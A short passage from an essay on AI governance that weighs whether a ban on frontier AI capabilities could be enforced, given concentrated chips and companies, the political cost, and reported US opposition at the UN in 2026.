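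A handful of companies train the strongest models, on expensive chips from a few suppliers, which would make a prohibition easier to enforce. Inspectors would have fewer places to visit than anyone policing wiretaps or drones. This advantage shrinks as training gets cheaper, so Scher and colleagues want to start early, though that means asking governments to act before the danger is obvious.

Governments that banned AI capabilities would also give up far more than Europe did by refusing GM maize, which few voters missed. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. Without the United States, a prohibition would not cover most of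 the companies it was meant to stop.
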